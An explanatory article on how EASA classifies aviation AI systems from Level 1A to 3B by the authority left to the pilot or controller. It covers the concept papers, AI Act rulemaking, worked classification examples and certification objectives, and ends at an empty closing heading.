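# EASA AI Levels 1A to 3B: classifying aviation AI by the authority left to the human

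## What the EASA levels are for and which documents define them

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, sorts aviation systems that contain artificial intelligence into three levels. At Level 1, the system assists a person, either by adding to what they perceive or by helping them decide. At Level 2, the person and the system work as a team, and the system makes some decisions and takes some actions itself under the person's oversight. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, the system decides and acts with a human in reserve or with no human in the operation. Each level has two sublevels, giving a scale from 1A to 3B. A system's place on the scale depends on what it does and how much authority the end user, typically a pilot or an air traffic controller, keeps. Authority here means the ability to make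 a decision without the other party's approval.

EASA uses the level to help decide how much and what kind of evidence an applicant should provide before the agency approves a system. Two tools might use the same neural network, one to highlight nearby aircraft on a display and the other to fly the avoiding manoeuvre itself. The second tool raises questions about who would notice a mistake and whether anyone could still correct it, which mostly do not arise with the first.

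### Why a learned model breaks the usual chain of evidence

Approval of conventional aviation software depends on traceability. Engineers write down what the system must do, break that into increasingly detailed requirements, write code for each one, and test the code against it. An auditor can then trace any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it. If code can't be traced to a requirement, engineers must remove it or explain why it should stay.

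The requirements for a neural network that recognises runways can be traced only partway. Engineers don't write a rule for what a runway looks like. They collect labelled images, and a training algorithm adjusts a very large number of parameters until the network's answers match the labels, so no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. Engineers can still specify how often the network must find the runway, and from what distance, but they cannot list every way a runway may look at dusk, in rain or with snow over its markings. The network learns the rest from its training data, sometimes picking up patterns nobody intended. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed this among the ways AI differs from ordinary software. It said that the flow-down of requirements may not fully describe how a learned model behaves, and that nobody can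 separate that behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. In 2021, in the first of its concept papers, EASA had already noted the common criticism that such models look like "unverifiable black boxes".

EASA's substitute is learning assurance, a set of planned actions. They give confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process and that the model generalises, meaning that it also performs well on new data. In the 2021 paper, the steps run from requirements through data management and training to verification of the trained model. Engineers then convert the model into the form that will run on the real hardware and verify it again. A later step returns to the requirements that designers allocated to the model at the start. Evidence about data and training has to provide the assurance that traceable code provided before.

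### The four building blocks

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, groups its guidance into four building blocks. In the first, trustworthiness analysis, the applicant describes the system, assigns its AI level, and assesses safety, information security and ethics. AI assurance combines learning assurance with explainability for the people who develop the system or examine its behaviour after operation. Human factors for AI covers the explanations users need in operation, how they share tasks with the system, and how they recover from errors. AI safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains because nobody can see fully inside the model.

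EASA has changed how it divides the framework, so a reference to "the four blocks" is ambiguous without a year. Issue 01, the 2021 paper, had separate blocks for learning assurance and explainability, and none for human factors. Issue 02 split explainability between developers and end users and moved the end users' part into a new human factors block, alongside human-AI teaming. That makes sense for a document that was extending to Level 2, where a pilot and a system share decisions and the pilot needs reasons in time to act on them. The September 2026 paper presented four "themes" instead, including one for transparency and one for ethics, but no separate theme for risk mitigation.

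### Where the functions come from

The question of what a system does has an older source than any EASA document. In 2000 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, and EASA adapted its categories. Their starting point was that "how automated is it?" is too coarse a question, because a machine can take over different stages of a job to different degrees. They named four:

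- **Information acquisition:** sensing and registering data, as when a radar picks up two aircraft.
- **Information analysis:** drawing inferences from the data, as when a program extends both tracks and finds that they will pass too close.
- **Decision-making:** choosing among options, for instance to turn one aircraft left.
- **Action implementation:** carrying out the choice, by sending the instruction or flying the turn.

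The original model rates automation separately for each of four stages, from fully manual to fully automatic. An autopilot that holds a heading chosen by the pilot rates high on action and low on decision. A conflict detector that finds the problem but leaves the controller to solve it rates high on analysis and has no automation of action.

EASA turned the profile of four functions into a single scale. Level 1A covers support for acquiring and analysing information, and Level 1B covers support for decisions. From Level 2 upward the system itself decides and acts, and the levels differ in how much authority the human keeps. It is far easier to attach requirements to a single grade than to four separate ratings, but a single grade loses detail, and some of the hard cases in classification are systems that do not automate the four functions in order. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant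 their model to help designers choose what to automate, by considering how each choice would affect an operator's workload, awareness and skills, whereas EASA applies the categories to a design that an applicant has already chosen.

Issue 02 has three main levels. EASA's September 2026 paper adds a fourth, Level 0, below them for systems that acquire and analyse information automatically, with no direct end-user interaction and no link to a decision.

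### AI level and criticality are separate scales

Aviation already had a scale for how bad a failure could be. Safety engineers grade what would happen if a function stopped or gave a wrong output, from no safety effect to catastrophic. That grade sets the assurance level, which is the rigour developers must show in their work. For aircraft, this is usually called the development assurance level (DAL), or IDAL for a single item of hardware or software, and runs from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E. Air traffic systems have software assurance levels (SWAL), and EASA's tables also use a scale marked AL.

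The AI level reflects how much authority is left to the human, but people easily mistake it for a ranking of danger. A system that only outlines the runway on a pilot's display during a landing in fog belongs at Level 1A, because it makes no decisions and moves no controls. Yet if it outlines a taxiway instead and the crew can see nothing else, people may die. A system that dims the cabin reading lights with no human involved has the highest autonomy on the scale, though its failure would only be a nuisance.

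Issue 02 therefore treats criticality and classification under separate headings and brings them together in a later chapter on proportionality, which sets out the objectives an applicant should meet. EASA's September 2026 paper links the two in practice by proposing that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the system. It adds that a tool may need no qualification at all if someone checks its output fully and independently. The crew in the fog have full formal authority, but it does them little good because they have no independent check on the system's output.

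### From the first roadmap to Issue 02

The levels come from a series of roadmaps and guidance papers, and no binding aviation rule contains them yet. The status of each document affects what EASA can require.

According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency set up an internal AI task force in October 2018 and published Roadmap 1.0 in February 2020. A roadmap is a plan for EASA's own work and places no duty on applicants. Roadmap 1.0 focused on machine learning, in which a system improves through exposure to data, and on its deep-learning branch.

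Concept Paper Issue 01 followed in December 2021 and covered Level 1 only. EASA wrote in the foreword that the paper was not "definitive or detailed guidance" and that nothing in it guaranteed a final approval. The paper has no general legal force, but it can shape a particular certification project if EASA refers to it in a Certification Review Item, a formal record of a point that EASA and the applicant have to settle. In May 2023, EASA stated in Roadmap 2.0 that certification projects were already applying its first two concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that existing rules did not foresee. The second paper was then still a draft, out for consultation since February.

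Roadmap 2.0 extended EASA's plans to cover logic- and knowledge-based systems, statistical methods, and hybrids of these with machine learning. It is an information document and, according to its disclaimer, should not be treated as legal advice.

Issue 02 appeared on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from EASA's representative in Southeast Asia. It added Level 2 and grew to 283 pages, from 174 in Issue 01. It has the same legal standing as Issue 01, with the same wording about definitive guidance. It still applies only to machine learning and deep learning, a narrower technical scope than the roadmap's. EASA places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in the hybrid category, which it left for later issues. An applicant could use the criteria in Issue 02 to reason about the level of a cockpit assistant built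 on such a model, but the document's assurance guidance is not intended to cover it.

### Article 108 and the move to formal rules

The levels moved towards regulation because EASA had always planned a rulemaking phase and because the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements reach aviation indirectly, through Article 108 of the *EU AI Act*. It amends the basic aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take them into account when it adopts implementing acts on AI systems that serve as safety components. Manufacturers of certified avionics will therefore encounter the requirements mainly through aviation rules. Because the Commission has to take the requirements into account rather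 than simply apply them, it has room to adapt them to existing certification practice.

EASA is doing this through rulemaking task RMT.0742. The terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the task into four subtasks. The first two produce a general framework in response to the Act, acceptable means of compliance (ways of meeting a rule that EASA recognises in advance) and explanatory guidance. The third adapts the rules of the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, and the fourth does the same for other domains such as aerodromes. The terms list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks for amendment, from initial airworthiness to ground handling. They also name Issue 02, a non-binding paper, as the basis of the work, making it the main source for the future rules.

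The first product was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a new set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the NPA covers Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, supervised and unsupervised. An NPA is a draft for public comment, and nobody has to comply with it before EASA issues a decision of its own or an opinion to the Commission.

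Level 3 is covered in detail only by draft guidance. On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) said the draft explores advanced automation, including operations in which the end user is remote or absent, and adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI. Because it is a draft, and would not be binding even when final, it has less authority than the material on Levels 1 and 2, for which EASA has both finished guidance and a proposed rule.

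Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law again when it took effect on 27 July 2026. As the commentary in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains, it adds the Article 108 duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation and leaves aviation's own authorities and procedures in place. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the transport technology partnership ERTICO, reports that the definition of "safety component" is also narrower, and now excludes systems that serve only user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance. This change may matter more for systems at the bottom of EASA's scale. EASA also describes Level 1 as assistance, but the two uses of the word should not be confused. The runway outline in fog, for example, is assistance in EASA's sense but would be hard to call general assistance.

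The next step is a second NPA, which will incorporate the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned it for 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (10 September 2026) reported that comments on the first NPA had closed in March, but EASA had not yet responded to them or published the second NPA. By early December, there was no sign of the second NPA, EASA's response or a final Issue 03. Issue 02 therefore remains the latest finished text on the levels, and a claim that "EASA requires" something at Level 2B usually means that EASA expects it in guidance or has proposed it in a draft.

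## How to assign a level to a system

In Issue 02, EASA expects an applicant to describe who will use a system, and for what, before assigning it a level, because the level depends on how the person and the system share the work.

### Describing the system first

The work starts with objective CO-01, which calls for a list of the end users with each one's role, responsibilities and expected training. EASA also wants the list to state whether each user will cooperate with the system, collaborate with it, or do neither. Level 2A involves cooperation and Level 2B involves collaboration, so the applicant has to give a provisional answer that later steps may overturn.

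For CO-02, the applicant lists each user's goals and the high-level tasks that serve them. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks, described at the highest level at which the person and the system interact. EASA's example is a pilot and a system whose goal is to manage the flight profile. One high-level task is to descend the aircraft, where the system handles speed and the pilot handles attitude and trim. Moving the throttle is a single task within the descent and is too small to classify.

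Under CO-03, the boundary of the system depends on the branch of aviation. For airborne equipment, a system is a set of related items arranged to perform a function. In air traffic management, EU law counts people, procedures and equipment as parts of a "functional system". A controller can therefore be both legally part of the system and the person who oversees it. Applicants in that field should specify which parts they mean when they write that "the system" decides something.

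The next two activities inform each other. For CO-04, the applicant writes a concept of operations, which explains how people will use the system. It covers who does which task, the conditions the system is designed for, and what happens when it performs badly. Most of the evidence about authority comes from this document. For CO-06, engineers break the system's functions into smaller ones and assign each to a piece of hardware or software, which shows where the machine-learning models sit. (CO-05, between the two, asks for a record of how end users' input shaped the design.)

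The applicant only then reaches CL-01, the objective to classify the system and justify the result. Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain a machine-learning model, so a conventional autopilot has no level, no matter how much of the flying it does.

### The six levels

The classification table in Issue 02 has two criteria: the function that designers give the system, and the authority that the end user keeps.

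| Level | What the system does towards the high-level task | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the user in acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the user's decision-making | Full |
| 2A, human-AI cooperation | Takes directed decisions and implements actions automatically | Full |
| 2B, human-AI collaboration | Decides and acts automatically, supervised by the user | Partial |
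| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, safeguarded by the user | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | Decides and acts automatically, with no supervision | Not applicable |

The functions come from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. A research project called HARVIS had already separated functions that support a person from those that a system performs automatically. EASA then divided the automatic ones according to what the person can still do:

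- **Directed:** the user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- **Supervised:** the user can actively monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions in relative independence. The two maintain a shared picture of the situation.
- **Safeguarded:** the user oversees the operation and, after an alert, can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. The user may then take back partial or full authority, if the concept of operations provides for that.
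- **Non-supervised:** no user takes part in the operation, so nobody can override the system.

The user has full authority at levels 1A, 1B and 2A, so the applicant has to distinguish them by the system's function. From 2B upward, the function hardly changes because the system decides and acts at all of these levels, so the classification depends on how much authority the user keeps.

### A radio assistant at each level

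An airliner crossing a region passes from one air traffic controller to the next, each with a separate radio frequency. The current controller announces the new frequency. The pilot repeats it aloud (the "readback"), tunes the radio and calls the next controller. Suppose a company uses a model that understands speech to build an assistant for this job.

In its simplest form, the assistant displays the controller's words and lists the frequencies in use nearby, which makes it Level 1A. It would stay at 1A if it also predicted when the next change was due, because EASA counts organising, combining and predicting information as augmentation when the aim is to improve what the user perceives and understands.

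A system reaches Level 1B when it helps the user choose between courses of action. In EASA's example, the assistant proposes a frequency and the pilot accepts or corrects it, which shows that a choice between two options is enough. A system that offers only some of the possible options is also Level 1B.

Levels 1A and 1B can be hard to tell apart. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that proposes hazard scenarios to safety analysts and scores each one for plausibility based on past incident reports. The tool relies on language models, which Issue 02 does not cover, but the boundary test still makes sense for it. Sorting scenarios by score looks like 1A. If analysts used the scores to decide which hazards to deal with first, the tool would be supporting a decision, and 1B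 would fit better.

At 2A, the assistant detects the new frequency, tunes the radio and notifies the pilot, who can check the frequency against the controller's instruction and change it back. The system now acts, and may decide, but the user can monitor and override all its actions and decisions. EASA's 2A examples involve landing. One system decides whether to land or climb away at the height where the crew must commit to one or the other, and the pilot can still climb away after the system has chosen to land. In another example, the pilot makes the decision and the system automatically sets up the aircraft for the approach.

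To qualify as 2B, a system must be able to take over some decision-making authority, share an understanding of the situation with the user, and change the division of tasks in real time. EASA calls the full set of tasks that could go to either party the allocation scheme, and who has which task at a given moment the allocation pattern. The scheme is fixed at both levels, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and can change during operation at 2B. A 2B radio assistant might detect that the pilot is busy avoiding a storm, offer to answer routine calls, and hand them back when the pilot asks. EASA gives the example of a virtual co-pilot that works in an aircraft with a reduced crew and uses natural language to agree with the pilot on who does what.

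Now suppose the aircraft carries cargo and has no crew on board. The assistant handles every call and alerts a remote operator only when something goes wrong, such as when it cannot make out an instruction. This is 3A, because the operator can override the assistant only after an alert, to keep the operation safe. EASA gives a comparable example of an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. If the company removes the operator, the assistant becomes 3B. In Issue 02, the only difference between 3A and 3B is whether there is an end user, and EASA planned to refine that test when it wrote the Level 3 guidance.

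A product's name does not reliably indicate its level. The annex of use cases in Issue 02 includes an automatic taxiing system that EASA studied with Boeing and listed as BEACON in the agenda for an August 2025 research day (EASA, 2025). Under the boundary tests, an auto-taxi system would be 2A if the pilot could check and override each of its decisions, and 3A if the aircraft taxied itself and alerted a person only when it could not continue. The annex also includes a pilot-AI teaming case called Proxima. Issue 02 uses "teaming" for both 2A and 2B, so the label does not determine the sublevel. A virtual co-pilot that shares the pilot's goals and renegotiates tasks in flight is 2B.

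### When more than one level fits

Products often combine several of these functions. When more than one level applies, EASA tells the applicant to assign the highest, based on the system's full capability. For example, an assistant that displays transcripts throughout a flight but automatically tunes the radio only twice is a 2A system.

The level is also static, because EASA uses it during development to decide which objectives apply. In many automation schemes, by contrast, the level can change with the phase of flight or drop when equipment fails. The radio assistant remains at 2A even if the pilot switches off automatic tuning or a fault leaves only the transcript working. Likewise, if one version of the assistant served both crewed airliners at 2B and uncrewed freighters at 3A, its full capability would put it at 3A. The company could avoid that by making a separate version for airliners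 without the 3A capability.

An applicant who is unsure which level applies should assume the higher one. This rule applies to uncertainty about how a person and a system share a task, but it doesn't justify grading the whole product by its most autonomous component.

### Slicing the system too finely

That mistake is easy to make because the functional analysis produces a long list of small functions just before classification begins. In the simplest radio assistant, one component separates speech from engine noise and another chooses between two possible transcriptions of a word. Both work automatically and without supervision, so an engineer who classified each component separately could conclude that a device for displaying text belongs at Level 3B. Under the highest-level rule, the whole product would then be classified as 3B, which is outside the scope of Issue 02 because that document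 stops at Level 2.

EASA warns against dividing a system up this way. The applicant should classify the high-level tasks from CO-02, in which the user and the system interact, and ignore functions that the user was never meant to oversee. The pilot's task is to communicate with air traffic control, and the simple assistant contributes information to that task, so Level 1A is correct. The applicant should also leave out tasks that the human performs alone or that belong to subsystems without machine learning.

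Choosing the high-level task still takes some judgement. "Communicate with air traffic control" and "change frequency" could both qualify, and a system that only helps with the first might fully perform the second. EASA uses the highest level of interaction, which favours the broader task. But the highest-level rule still applies within that task, so an applicant can't define the task broadly to get a 1B classification for an assistant that tunes automatically.

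### Who acts at Level 1?

The boundary between 1B and 2A is harder to draw because EASA's statements about automatic action in Issue 02 are inconsistent. In Section B.5, an overview of the levels, EASA writes that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. The guidance to CL-01 repeats that only the user implements the selected action, but a note to it allows a Level 1 system to implement some actions automatically, depending on the concept of operations, and states that this doesn't affect the level. But EASA then assigns Level 2A to a system that automatically carries out a course of action the user has chosen.

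Suppose the radio assistant proposes a frequency, the pilot presses "accept", and the radio retunes. The note would allow this to be classified as 1B, but the description of 2A also seems to cover it, since a machine carried out the pilot's decision.

One way to reconcile the statements is to ask which equipment acts. If the assistant only fills in a number, and the existing radio tunes to it when the pilot presses the button, the machine-learning part has only made a suggestion. That would be 1B, in line with EASA's example of a pilot validating a suggested frequency. If the assistant also tuned the radio, checked for a signal and called the controller, it would be carrying out a course of action, and 2A would fit. EASA doesn't state this reading, and its approach example weakens it, since conventional machinery presumably moves the flaps there too. An applicant who relies on this reading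 should state in the concept of operations what starts each action and which equipment performs it. If the level is still unclear, the rule on doubt points to 2A.

### Can the person really intervene?

Choosing between 2B and 3A is difficult because it depends on whether the user's authority is real. EASA calls it a strong prerequisite of Level 2 that the user can intervene in every decision "and/or" action of the system. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether the user must be able to stop a decision before it takes effect. This hardly matters for a wrongly tuned radio, which a pilot can correct in seconds. But if the assistant reads back the wrong altitude, the controller has already heard it. To intervene in that action, the pilot would have to see the words before transmission, with enough time to stop them.

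An override button isn't enough to show that a system belongs at Level 2, because EASA's definition also requires that a supervising user be able to monitor the system's tasks actively. For example, an operator with thirty aircraft might have a button that silences the radio assistant on each. The operator can stop any of the assistants but cannot follow thirty conversations at once, and will normally learn of a mistake from an alert. This system belongs at Level 3A, even if the company's documents describe the operator as supervising.

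EASA wrote in its September 2026 conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants, among other things, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. This also seems the right question for deciding between 2B and 3A. The answer depends on how much time the person has to react, what they can see, and what else they are doing. The guidance to CL-01 sets no minimum reaction time and no maximum number of aircraft per operator, so the applicant has to argue each case. Applicants also have an incentive to argue for 2B, because Issue 02 has no guidance for Level 3 systems.

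### What the later drafts change

The proposed rule, NPA 2025-07, appears to keep the lower levels much as they were. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, 1A is information augmentation, 1B decision-making support, 2A directed automatic decisions and 2B supervised collaboration. These labels match the table in Issue 02, but they don't explain how to choose between adjacent levels, so an applicant preparing for the rule needs the wording of the NPA itself.

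A bigger change is Level 0, which EASA calls "non-decisional information automation" and reserves for systems with no direct end-user interaction and no link to a decision. Issue 02 has no obvious place for such a system. For example, a model that sorts old radio recordings for an archive neither augments a user's perception, as at Level 1A, nor makes decisions, as at Level 3B.

The line between Level 0 and Level 1 is less clear. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, bases it solely on whether an end user is in direct contact with the AI. The September paper has two conditions, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a model estimates the quality of a radio signal and passes the estimate to a conventional program, which selects an antenna. No pilot deals with the model, so it is Level 0 by the essay's test.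 But its output leads directly to a decision, which should rule out Level 0 under EASA's description. It is worth checking the wording of the draft before claiming the lower level for such a system.

The documents also use the term "human-AI teaming" differently. The essay reports that the draft uses it as another name for collaboration at 2B, while in the finished guidance, Issue 02, it covers all of Level 2. A product described as "a human-AI teaming system" could therefore be 2A or 2B under Issue 02, but only 2B under the draft as the essay describes it.

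The new wording at the top of the scale may affect pilots who are on board but not closely involved. EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 describes a remote or absent end user, which matches the essay's account of 3A, where the human safeguards the system from a distance. Issue 02, however, mentions a pilot in the cockpit when it explains the limited oversight that separates 3A from 2B. For example, a pilot might rest in the cockpit during cruise and take over only when an alarm sounds. That arrangement fits 3A under Issue 02 because the pilot's authority depends on an alert. If the final Issue 03 made remoteness part of the definition, the same pilot would no longer fit 3A, and would still be too little involved for 2B.

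## What each level adds to certification

Chapter D of Issue 02 lists about 130 objectives. How each one applies depends on the AI level and on the assurance level of the item that contains the model. The assurance level comes from the applicant's safety assessment under objective SA-01.

The AI level determines which objectives are relevant. Some apply from 1A upward, some from 1B, some from 2A, and some only at 2B. None drops out as the level rises, so a 2B system carries everything a 1A system does and more. The assurance level determines how strictly the applicant must meet a relevant objective. In the most demanding case the applicant should satisfy it "with independence", meaning that someone other than the person who did the work checks it. In the next case the applicant should simply satisfy it, and in the last the choice is the applicant's. EASA lines up the aviation scales in five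 columns, from strictest to least strict:

| General scale | Aircraft | Air traffic systems |
|---|---|---|
| AL 1 | DAL A | SWAL 1 |
| AL 2 | DAL B | none |
| AL 3 | DAL C | SWAL 2 |
| AL 4 | none | SWAL 3 |
| AL 5 | DAL D | SWAL 4 |

The table uses graphic symbols to mark which objectives apply, and these disappear when someone copies it as plain text. A checklist made from that copy lists every objective but doesn't show which ones apply, so applicants should work from the PDF.

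### What depends on the AI level

At Level 1A, EASA expects the user's work to change little and sees no need for new human factors guidance. For large aeroplanes, the specification CS 25.1302 already requires a flight deck designed to prevent crew errors and help crews manage those that still occur. For air traffic control, EASA found no equivalent that covers the whole field and to which it could attach human factors requirements for AI, and it refers applicants to non-binding material from European air traffic bodies.

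Explanations for the user begin at Level 1B, because a person who has to accept or reject a suggestion needs grounds for the decision. Under EXP-10, the applicant identifies which outputs need explaining. Other objectives cover clarity (EXP-11), relevance to the user's judgement (EXP-12), the amount of detail (EXP-13) and timing (EXP-15). Under EXP-16 the user can ask for more, and under EXP-17 the applicant ensures that the explanation is valid. Too much detail can make an explanation useless to a pilot with seconds to act. Timing also depends on the action. For example, EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, because the gear changes how the aircraft flies.

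The teaming objectives, HF-01 to HF-09, are for Level 2B, according to their introduction. However, a 2A applicant would be unwise to skip HF-04, on asking the user for a cross-check, because under its guidance 2A systems must also give feedback in time for the user to double-check or veto a decision.

The communication objectives also depend on the interface. HF-10 to HF-15 apply if the user and the system converse in natural language, and include detecting and resolving misunderstandings. HF-16 covers spoken commands with a fixed syntax, and HF-17 to HF-20 cover gestures. None of these apply to a system that communicates only through a screen, without speech or gestures.

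For error management, the applicant designs the system to make user errors less likely (HF-26), tolerate them (HF-28), and help detect and report them (HF-29 and HF-30). If the system itself fails, it should diagnose the problem, propose a solution and help the user carry it out (HF-31 to HF-33). Users should also know that the system keeps failure logs (HF-34).

### The radio assistant from 1B to 2B

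Suppose the radio assistant from the previous section is at DAL D. At 1B it proposes a frequency, and the explainability objectives apply. It might show the controller's words beside the frequency so the pilot can see where it came from. The assistant has to recognize speech on the radio, but the pilot doesn't talk to it, so the natural-language objectives arguably don't apply yet.

At Level 2A, the assistant tunes the radio itself, so the pilot now needs to know what it has done soon enough to reverse the action. EASA expects feedback on decisions and actions at this level but doesn't consider two-way communication essential.

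Level 2B adds much more:

| Objective | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|
| HF-01 | Its own representation of the situation, including the state of the pilot |
| HF-02, HF-03 | Means to improve the pilot's awareness and support a shared picture |
| HF-04 | A way to request a cross-check where procedures call for one, perhaps before a readback |
| HF-05 | The ability to spot a poor strategy in a complex situation, argue for a better one and handle a refusal |
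| HF-06 | In abnormal conditions, a diagnosis, its root cause, a remedy and the likely consequences |
| HF-07 | Detection of poor decisions by the pilot when time is short, with an alert and help |
| HF-08 | Alternative solutions, with reasons |
| HF-09 | The ability to change who does which task during the flight |

EASA's examples suit this product well. For HF-06, EASA describes a system that issues clearances by voice and must recognise that a transmitter failure is preventing its messages from reaching any aircraft. For HF-09, a pilot tells the system to handle communication for the rest of the flight. If the pilot and assistant agree on this by talking, HF-10 to HF-15 also apply.

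Many of the requirements in the table are for new capabilities, so a company can't move from 2A to 2B just by writing more documents. EASA expected Levels 1A to 2A to need no change to the aircraft certification rules, but thought 2B would need new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications. In March 2024 it also thought 2B would probably require further breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have improved greatly at both since then, but they remain outside the scope of Issue 02.

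The assistant may also need a higher assurance level than DAL D, because a wrong altitude in a readback could put two aircraft on the same path, while a wrong frequency is usually a nuisance. If the 2B version handles altitude clearances, the applicant has to repeat the safety assessment, and a higher assurance level would make the other objectives stricter too.

### Learning assurance in practice

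Learning assurance already applies at Level 1. For the radio assistant, engineers first define the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the model should work (DA-03). The ODD might cover accents, engine noise and radio quality. They collect recordings that match these conditions (DM-01), check the transcripts that serve as labels (DM-02-SL), and split the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06).

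After training, the applicant tests the model on the recordings set aside for this purpose (LM-09) and checks that it is stable across the whole ODD (LM-12) and robust in adverse conditions (LM-13). The applicant then shows that converting the model for aircraft hardware hasn't degraded it (IMP-06) and repeats the main tests on the converted version (IMP-08 to IMP-10).

Ordinary software tests can't replace this work. Engineers usually measure how much of the code their tests exercise. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron in a neural network takes some part in processing every input, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage. That test would reveal almost nothing about how the network would handle the next recording.

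Objective LM-04, one of the harder ones, calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound is an upper limit on how much worse the model is likely to perform on new data than on its development data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, applicants typically combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and the MLEAP research project has been looking for practical ways to do it. EASA acknowledged in Issue 02 that some demanding objectives for the most critical systems still had no agreed means of compliance.

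The evidence also depends on how well the applicant has described the operation. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) treats the concept of operations, the operational domain and the operational design domain (ODD) as central, and finds that applicants lack further guidance on them. If the ODD omits a common accent, for example, the assistant can pass every test but misunderstand speakers with that accent on an ordinary flight.

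*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports similar problems in a low-criticality example, a camera system that recognises vehicles from reconnaissance aircraft. The researchers marked down the system's data because some images had no details of lighting or weather, and they found that noise reduced its performance. Their method, which is not EASA's, grades a system by model complexity as well as by criticality and AI level. They put this one at DAL D and Level 2A. Under Issue 02, a system that only identifies vehicles for an operator looks more like 1A, so grading it 2A would add human factors objectives it doesn't need.

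### The ceiling on criticality

For now, some systems can't get approval at any AI level. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would initially not accept applications whose AI/ML constituents contain items at IDAL A or B, SWAL 1 or 2, or AL 1, 2 or 3. An AI/ML constituent is the part of the system that holds the model, together with the hardware and software around it. EASA cited limited experience with the guidance and missing means of compliance, and said it would revisit the limit.

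The limit allows cockpit tools at IDAL C but not air traffic tools at AL 3 or SWAL 2, although the objectives table puts all three levels in the same column. The highest level allowed for air traffic systems is SWAL 3.

EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside the constituent. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give an item a lower level than the function it serves, because an independent part would contain its failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues take EASA's rule to mean that developers must apply the full rigour of the assigned level to the machine-learning part, even when it is a small component of the system.

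The limit in Chapter D does not specify a type of learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that EASA accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before it enters service. Yet Issue 02 has an objective, DM-02-UL, solely for unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels. A company with an unsupervised model should agree with EASA on which assurance levels are open to that model before designing for IDAL C.

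### First projects and the American alternative

*EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, told a conference in October 2024 that the framework would enable certification of a Level 1 system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers and suppliers had submitted applications, with the first formal approvals expected by the end of 2025. *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* (Dubois) reports that runway overrun alerting might come first, followed by traffic detection. Both fit the bottom of the scale, and EASA gives traffic detection as an example of Level 1A. All three reports are forecasts, and none names a system that EASA had approved.

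The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual applications. It uses Issue Papers to record how an applicant will deal with a novel certification question, and plans to develop broader standards from what it learns. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe an early case, Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at DAL D and gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results.

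Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, and the FAA approved an Issue Paper recording it. The agreement settled how Collins could show that the network meets the rules, but it did not approve a product for use. On EASA's scale, the function would probably be 1B, since it helps the pilot choose an altitude. It might also fall under SU-01 and SU-02, which apply when a model stands in for a more complex one and engineers can compare the two.

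The FAA's method produces agreements that have been tested on a real product, but the next applicant's product may raise different questions. EASA's objectives let a company see most of what to expect before it starts designing, although EASA wrote many of them before anyone had tried to meet them in a full project. The two approaches differ less in practice than their descriptions suggest, because EASA also settles early cases individually, through special conditions and Certification Review Items, and both agencies are starting with models that don't change in service.

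### What the drafts would change

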